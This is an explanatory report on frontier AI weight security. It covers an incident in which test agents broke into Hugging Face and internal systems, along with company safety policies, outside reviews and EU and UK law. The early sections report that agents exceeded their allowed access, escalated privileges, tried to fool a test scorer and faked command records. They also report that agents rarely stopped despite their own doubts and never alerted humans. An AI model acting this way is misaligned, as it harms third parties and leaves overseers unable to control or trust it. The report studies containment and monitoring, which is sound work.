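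Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, though OpenAI says this activity was separate and did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. During the ExploitGym runs, agents replaced a trusted file in the package store with their own, which is a supply chain attack from inside. OpenAI found no sign that any other machine ran the file. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to become administrators of a cluster of servers, and from there reached access tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps its secrets. OpenAI does not list model weights among what they reached, but a human intruder with those tokens would have been much closer to the weights.

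### Why they did it

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face's files would show them how to fool the scorer.

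OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Any of the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack took off soon joined it. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

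The investigators describe the limits of these findings at length. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information and chose the dates they could examine. Those dates did not include the compromise of 19 July. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company can redact it. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they come from a near-complete copy of the board, but the split between motives is much less certain.

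The incident was extreme in scale, but it was not the only one of its kind. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Would defences against states have stopped the agents?

The first SL5 draft calls misaligned or compromised models a distinct kind of insider threat and says they may sabotage research or copy themselves out. But Thiergart and colleagues add no measures aimed at such models. They argue that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed here, and they expect later versions to cover the threat in more detail.

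The July incident supports them on containment. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet connection, but the package store did, and the agents got out through it. On an air-gapped SL5 network, the agents would have needed another route to Hugging Face. Inside a weight enclave, they could not have run unsigned programs.

Inside the air gap, the overlap is smaller. Agents running experiments on the outer SL5 network could still coordinate through any shared service that lets them leave a trace. The agents behind the first message board, in May, didn't need a security flaw, because they used credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Background checks and travel rules do nothing against a model. The nearest equivalent to vetting is training, but when OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found that they had rewarded models for getting at hidden answers and probing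 systems they were not supposed to touch, and that models did so more often as training went on.

A company also responds differently to its own software than to a spy. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in May. On 27 June, after an automated alert, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that someone had taken over the package store with administrator powers. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. If the same evidence had pointed to a foreign intelligence service, OpenAI would almost certainly have shut down far more. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA have since published for agent incidents are more useful here than the SL5 draft, because they cover this kind of event.

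Investigators of human insiders depend on logs, and the agents interfered with those too. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer. A company that wants to rely on such records has to keep them where no agent can change them. It also needs a practical way to read them, since a person working eight hours a day, at one item a minute, would take 146 days to read the 70,000 messages and files.

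OpenAI plans to strengthen isolation, create a central incident-response process, and have models monitor its agents' reasoning. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Those safeguards existed in July, but OpenAI had left them out of the tests. A developer will always need to test some models with their safeguards off, and those tests most need a barrier the model cannot get past by persuasion or hacking, and a person with the authority to stop them.

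## How do AI companies tie security to a model's abilities, and who checks?

Strong security costs money and slows research, so developers do not apply it to every model. Most leading developers have published frontier safety policies that set out in advance how much protection a model will need as its abilities grow. The policies follow an if-then pattern. A capability threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Tests show whether a given model can do it. If it can, the company must have certain protections in place, both against misuse by customers and against theft of the weights.

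METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine had both capability thresholds and commitments to protect weights. Cohere and NVIDIA committed to protecting weights without setting thresholds, and the Korean company Naver did neither. Some laws now require large developers to publish such policies, though the companies still choose their own thresholds and protections.

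The if-then pattern lets a company match its spending to the danger and set the rule before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date. Its weak point is the test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from them is low. But a model that passes these tests might still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials are also so slow that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

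### What ASL-3 requires

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical education. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. The model did clearly better than an earlier one on some of the tests, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

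The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers listed in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) include activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling one out. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the ten or so other groups with comparable resources. It is close to RAND's SL3, except that SL3 also requires protection against insiders.

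Anthropic's threat model for ASL-3 covered six attack vectors: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, privilege escalation, and data exfiltration. The company then added more than 100 controls.

- Caps limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic called its caps preliminary in 2025, and expected them to become tight enough over time to make an unnoticed theft very difficult.
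- Two-party control applies to anyone who needs access to the weights. The employee logs in with a physical key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires.
- Allowlisting lets staff computers run only approved programs.
- Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review the routine changes.

The standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would have to work on security. Anthropic reported a figure of 5.2%, which included "security-adjacent" roles.

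### The insiders it leaves out

On 14 May 2025, the month of the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, ASL-3 had until then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic described this as a minor revision.

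The change is larger than it sounds because the definition of "sophisticated insider" covers anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A new researcher with no hacking experience counts if she can ask for an hour's access.

These are the employees best placed to take the weights. Anthropic still has controls on them, including the need for a second person's approval, but it no longer promises that the controls will be enough. This also weakens its promise about outsiders, because a company that cannot say its defences would stop an engineer will find it difficult to say they would stop a criminal using that engineer's account. The physical key does make that kind of attack harder.

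### Version 3.0 separates plans from recommendations

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separately lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do and its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The table shows the three thresholds for which the recommendations address stolen weights.

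| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that theft would not make a catastrophe much more likely, with precautions against opportunistic thieves |
| Help expert-backed teams to make new and far deadlier weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
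| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research into security, and central records of AI development that AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, plus protection against malicious insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic's plan names no security level above ASL-3. For the most capable models, Anthropic promises to research ways to stop the best-resourced attackers, but does not commit to stopping them by any date. The industry recommendation would restrict insiders as senior as a company's chief executive, while ASL-3 does not cover the threat from any researcher who can request access.

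Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that a model reaches the threshold for automated research when it doubles the pace of progress in AI abilities, not just the productivity of researchers. It also made explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, more power over outside reviews. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons. According to Anthropic, the current version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

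### Can one developer do this alone?

One reason Anthropic gives for the split is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that ASL-3 was affordable but higher levels may not be, and cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". It also says that governments have moved slowly and that ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade others to act.

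Critics answer that every company can reason this way, so each waits for the others. Other companies have clauses similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind presents its measures as recommendations and says that adopting them may depend on whether other companies do.

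Anthropic's argument is also better at explaining why a company would not pause than why it would not guard its weights. A company that pauses falls further behind its competitors every day, whereas one that adds a hardware limit or a second approver loses some convenience. RAND's remark about impossibility concerns SL5, but the recommendation that Anthropic declined to adopt for itself is SL4. RAND did not call SL4 impossible but expected it to reduce productivity noticeably, so the obstacle to SL4 is mostly lost productivity.

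Competition matters when rivals have equally capable models, since a thief will take the one with the weakest protection. It matters much less to a company that is ahead, because nobody else has the same thing to steal. Anthropic accepts this, and promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate top-level research, and that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise will rarely apply, because companies don't usually know what their competitors are about to finish.

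In November 2026, Anthropic unilaterally accepted a delay to one of its models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the model's public release and limited its use by employees. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (SecurityWeek, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the model's training was delayed by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Evidently, a leading developer can exercise some caution without waiting for others. However, the stated purpose was to improve filters against misuse and controls on unauthorised actions by the model, so the delay is little evidence of whether the company could also afford SL4.

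### How other companies' policies compare

The next table sets Anthropic's policy beside four others. The entries for the other companies describe the versions in force in December 2025.

| Company | Thresholds | Protection for weights | Does it name a RAND level? | If the protections are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with weapons, opportunities for sabotage, automated research | ASL-3 or better | SL4, but only as a recommendation to the industry | It explains the gap in a public report, and promises to delay only in certain situations |
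| OpenAI | "High" if a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, "Critical" if it creates a new kind | "Appropriate security controls" from High upwards, with further safeguards during development at Critical | No | It does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | A recommended level for each threshold | Yes, from about SL2 to about SL4 | It has conditions for halting deployment and development |
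| Meta | Moderate, high or critical, by how far the model helps someone to cause a catastrophe | Limits on staff access and protection against theft | No | It stops development if a model is critical and it cannot reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | Low to critical, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Stronger protection as the risk level rises | No | It has conditions for halting deployment and development |

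When a company names a RAND level, outsiders can see which attackers it intends to stop. Google DeepMind's policy is the clearest of the five about this, although its levels are only recommendations. The phrase "appropriate security controls" could describe almost anything, and OpenAI does not state which classes of attacker its controls must withstand.

METR found that Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for stopping a model's deployment but none for stopping its development. The difference matters for security because a thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced them. A company that only postpones the launch may still have a dangerous model on a poorly protected server.

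The if-then pattern can also miss models that nobody plans to launch. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article from about May 2026, lists several kinds that developers keep for internal use, including models with their safeguards removed for testing and models trained to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study the behaviour. Small variants like these may never be tested against a capability threshold, in which case they cannot trigger a stricter requirement.

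The article proposes that companies keep an inventory of their internal models, sort them automatically by risk, and give those more dangerous than the best public model enough security to stop OC4 attackers. This would cost less than protecting every model at that level, and companies could test stricter rules on a few models first. Several companies would still need to act together, and the article expresses hope that they will update their policies jointly.

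### What a risk report shows

Outsiders need some way to tell whether a company is following its own policy. To help them, Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it describes its models' abilities, the threats it has considered and the protections in place, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the full version. Anthropic says it omits material from the public version mainly because of legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and public safety.

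The public safety reason for withholding details applies to weight security more than to almost anything else, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. Outsiders are therefore likely to learn very little about weight security, even though it is where they most need evidence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misalignment is more than 65 pages long, and its subsection on model weight security takes up less than a page.

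Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it grades itself. It says these are not hard commitments. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, and the company announced on 2 April that it had done so, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect. A launch is easy to confirm but does not show whether the projects produced results. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

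Another goal, with a clearer measure of success, was for Anthropic to build an internal method for getting past its own filters that would match or beat all the outside hackers it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company compared its automated system with the bug bounties (rewards to outsiders for finding flaws) it had run between April and September. This was a real test, though Anthropic both ran and marked it. It also concerned the misuse of models, and nothing on that scale is public for the theft of weights.

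### Who reviews the reports

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up top-level research and the redactions are so extensive that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. The company's chief executive, its board, the Trust or the officer in charge of the policy decides whether the redactions are that extensive. In February, Anthropic's models did not yet require a review.

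The rules for a required review are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including their view of the redactions, within 30 days. They can publish anything except confidential details. Separately, about once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

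METR has carried out two reviews on different terms. For its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it received an unredacted report and other material. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, and it commented on what the company had left out of the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review in October, based on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review. It did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. The veto still matters because readers would never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked.

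Both METR reviews deal with what a model might do on its own initiative. A good result is weak evidence that the company's defences would stop spies and thieves, because a reviewer who reads a report learns what the company believes about those defences but cannot find weaknesses the company has missed.

### Certificates and hired attackers

Certificates and penetration tests come closer to checking the defences themselves. In 2025, Anthropic was certified to two international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management. It also had a Level 2 rating from the Cloud Security Alliance and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over several months. These are useful evidence of orderly management, but they have the usual limits of process certificates.

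In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. Anthropic uses such testers regularly, and says that early outside audits produced important suggestions for improving the design of its ASL-3 controls. Penetration tests give a company the most direct evidence it can get about its security, but it usually keeps the results private, for the same good reason that it redacts its reports.

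The size of the test also limits what a company can learn from it. Suppose four testers spend three weeks on a company's systems, for a total of 12 person-weeks. A ten-person OC3 team working for four months puts in about 170 person-weeks, or 14 times as much. An OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year puts in 5,200. A company that passes the test has good evidence that it can resist opportunistic hackers, but much weaker evidence that it can resist anyone else.

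### Are the leading companies at SL3?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that security at frontier companies is "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but it cites no test or audit for the estimate. Its specific evidence comes mainly from what Anthropic has published. Two of Anthropic's controls, allowlisting and a cap on outgoing data, resemble SL4 measures, although Anthropic enforced the cap through its network and SL4 calls for it to be enforced in hardware.

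The published measures partly support the estimate. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had two-party control and traps for intruders, which are both SL3 measures. But a system must also stop insiders to reach SL3, and Anthropic has declined to promise that it can stop the insiders who matter most. Even a full list of SL3 measures would not confirm the estimate, because RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can stop.

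Past incidents suggest that the industry's security is below SL3. In spring 2026, besides the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, Anthropic exposed information about that model through a badly configured publishing system and accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The same article that places the industry at SL3 says these lapses show "a low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with its estimate. However, none of these lapses involved weights, which a company may guard far better than its website. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system.

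SL3 is therefore a reasonable guess at what the best-defended companies are aiming for. There is little public evidence that any of them has reached it, and even less about companies that publish fewer details than Anthropic.

### Letting evaluators in

Outsiders could verify much more if companies gave them deeper access, but each person with access is another possible source of a leak, as Meta found with LLaMA. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine this conflict for RUSI, a British defence and security research institute. They consulted 39 experts, some from the AI companies, and held three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access such frameworks recommend.

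Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. At AL1 (black-box access), evaluators send prompts and see answers. At AL2 (grey-box access), they also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word, and may be able to fine-tune the model. At AL3 (white-box access), they can examine everything, including the weights and the training data.

Each increase in access to the model improves the evaluation. Black-box testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and they may mistake the cause of what they see because they don't know how the developer built the model. An evaluator looking for a backdoor or a hidden goal would have particular reason to want access to more than the model's answers.

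Each step also has its own dangers, which Hurel and colleagues set out in an access–risk matrix. A "high" rating means the access is a main way of causing the harm, and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. This is part of the matrix.

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
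|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| The servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues rate access to a model's prompts and answers as a medium risk for theft because they count distillation as model theft. They conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, and that no kind is free of risk. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends make almost every other risk worse.

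Most of the remedies are ordinary security practice. The developer issues passwords that expire automatically and logs what evaluators do. Contracts require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data. The developer also has evaluators study the weights inside a sealed environment, where they could run a program over the weights and take away only the findings, much as a researcher would in an SL5 enclave. But the evaluator then has to trust an environment controlled by the company it is checking. Attestation might help, since a chip can prove which software it is running.

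The ratings are informed opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are theoretical, and several of the real cases used as illustrations did not involve evaluators. The matrix covers only people who misuse or mishandle access, not models that misbehave.

That omission looks more serious after the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its safeguards against hacking. This happened without anyone stealing a password or leaking a file, so evaluators need to contain the models they test as well as protect them from theft. A small evaluation group may find that harder than a large developer.

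Companies are nevertheless starting to give evaluators more access. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators should be able to notice things that a redacted report would not show. If they can also request time on the systems that process the weights, they will meet Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic does not promise to stop under ASL-3.

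## What do European laws require?

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike a developer's own safety policy, which the developer can change. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its security requirements depend on what a system is used for or how capable a model is.

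### Systems used for high-stakes decisions

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used in a listed field such as hiring, credit or policing. The job-applicant screening program in NIST's January outline would normally qualify, but the furniture shop's support agent almost certainly would not.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must keep managing the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. This resembles ordinary threat modelling, but the risks that count are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than the provider's own losses.

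Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, lists the problems specific to AI. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Term in Article 15 | What it could mean for a program that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false records in the training data so that the program favours one college |
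| Model poisoning | The provider builds on a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant hides text in a CV that raises their score |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider works out details of past applicants from the program's answers |
| Model flaws | A defect in the model gives an attacker an opening |

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act does not clearly cover weight theft. It begins with attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying the weights alters none of these. To be covered, theft would have to count as a confidentiality attack, which is one of the attacks the provision lists. The provider needs measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate", so it first decides which of them matter.

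In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte et al. find that these provisions have shortcomings and use terms differently from machine-learning researchers. For example, researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity.

### The missing standards

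Harmonised standards are supposed to turn legal terms like "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the European Commission's request, including one on risk management (prEN 18228) and one on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor compliance with ETSI's EN 304 223 creates this presumption.

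The standards are late, and lawmakers have postponed the deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the late standards as one of its reasons. The duties for high-risk systems in the listed fields now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards before the duties began.

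The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 and never redesigned could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Providers can count compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, towards Article 15 where the two sets of requirements overlap.

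### The most capable models

The EU AI Act's most important duties for frontier weights apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

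Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining "adequate" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

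Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk, and Commitment 6 of that chapter covers security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

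### Which attackers a developer must plan for

A company that signs the code must define a Security Goal that states which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The general standards from NIST, ISO and ETSI leave this choice open, but the code sets a minimum, given in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The first group a signatory must include is outside attackers without state backing. The code describes them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Apart from the currency, this is almost exactly RAND's description of an OC3 criminal syndicate.

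The second group is insiders, which the definition says include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, as well as AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Anthropic has signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes from the threats it covers any employee who can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic therefore needs a broader security goal for the code than the one in ASL-3.

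The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", but the code does not specify when a developer should expect a foreign intelligence service. Signatories must consider their models' current and expected abilities. For a leading model, these surely suggest that states should be expected, but a company could cover only the minimum and argue that it had complied.

### The listed measures

An appendix lists the protections, each with an objective and a way of meeting it.

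| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable drives, regular updates |
| Unreleased weights | A register of every copy, encryption in storage and transit, confidential computing "as appropriate", restricted entry to data centres |
| Interfaces to the weights | Approved people and software only, checked at least every six months, with code reviews and limits on outgoing data |
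| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes that confine models, checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | Outside security reviews, hired attackers, bug bounties, tests of employees' integrity, a team that responds to alerts |

Two of the listed measures, confidential computing and integrity tests, first appear in RAND's benchmarks at SL4, so the list is somewhat more demanding than the OC3 minimum suggests. Signatories can replace a listed measure if they meet the same objective another way and explain how. They can also introduce the measures in stages as a model's abilities grow.

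The commitment does not apply at all to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The code does not specify how to compare capabilities. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, and its developer would have to decide whether that makes it inferior.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

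*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and none of the six Chinese companies named in the American distillation advisory is on the list.

Article 55 applies to a company whether or not it signs the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its protection is adequate. It could present its own controls, tests and audits, but it would have to argue from scratch that they were enough. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

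Signing the code does not prove compliance either. According to the code's stated objectives, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, even following it is not conclusive evidence. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has also accepted that signatories may need time to put the security measures in place.

### One theft, from threat model to fine

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. The signatory's threat model includes a criminal gang that steals an engineer's login, reaches a server holding the weights and sends them out in pieces. The table shows how the code and the Act apply to this risk.

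| Step | What the company has to do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Assess the risks that could follow from theft of the weights | Which routes to study, how likely each is, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Security Goal | Include the gang, because it fits the code's minimum attacker | Whether to plan for anyone stronger |
| Control | Make it harder to copy the weights through any interface that can reach them, for example by capping outgoing data | How low to set the cap, or which other measure to use |
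| Written commitment | Describe its protections in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it | How much detail to include, since the framework needs only a high-level description |
| Report before release | Give the AI Office a Model Report with the goal, every security measure and an explanation of how the measures meet the goal | How to argue that they do |
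| Report after a theft | Send an initial report within five days of learning of the theft, or of having good reason to suspect it | When a suspicion is strong enough to start the clock |
| Fine | Answer the AI Office's questions and defend its decisions | Very little, though it can challenge a fine in court |

The company's discretion matters most in the control it chooses. Two companies could both truthfully write that they limit outgoing data, even if one set the cap at 32 megabits per second and the other at 1. A gang that compressed the weights sixteenfold could steal them in under nine hours at the higher cap, but would need more than 11 days at the lower one.

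The Model Report limits that freedom somewhat, because in it the company has to explain how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance. The code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example. The AI Office may therefore see a comparison with RAND's levels that the company has never published.

If the weights are stolen, the company updates its first report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures and repaired the harm where possible, even though the weights cannot be made secret again.

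The ceiling for a fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the most it could pay is

3% × €20 billion = €600 million.

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. To fine a company whose weights were stolen, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken its duties intentionally or negligently, for instance by leaving a copy of the weights on an unprotected server or by hiding the theft. A company that had followed the code's measures and reported on time would have a strong defence, even if its cap turned out to be too high.

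### Who protects the building?

Article 55 makes the developer responsible for its model's physical infrastructure, but developers often rent space in another company's data centre. The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law from 2022, requires companies that run data centres for others to manage security risks, including those from suppliers. They must also report significant incidents in stages: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The maximum fine that national authorities can impose on large operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

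Under NIS2, a data centre that a company runs only for its own purposes does not count as a data centre service. A developer that trains models in its own data centre may therefore fall outside the rules for those services, although NIS2 could still cover it for another activity, such as selling cloud computing. The directive has no requirements specific to model weights.

NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. A Commission proposal of November 2025 would also amend NIS2, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU.

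The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024, but that status does not create security duties for their operators. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create such duties for operators of data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Because the second threshold is far below the size of a frontier training site, the Bill would cover developers' own data centres more clearly than NIS2 does.

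The Bill was still changing in the autumn of 2026. In August the UK government floated further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Detailed rules will follow in secondary legislation, so operators do not yet know exactly what they must do.

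### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August. There are no fines in the public record so far.

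The break-in at Hugging Face came less than three weeks before the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so if the code's five-day limit applied, an initial report was due by 25 July.

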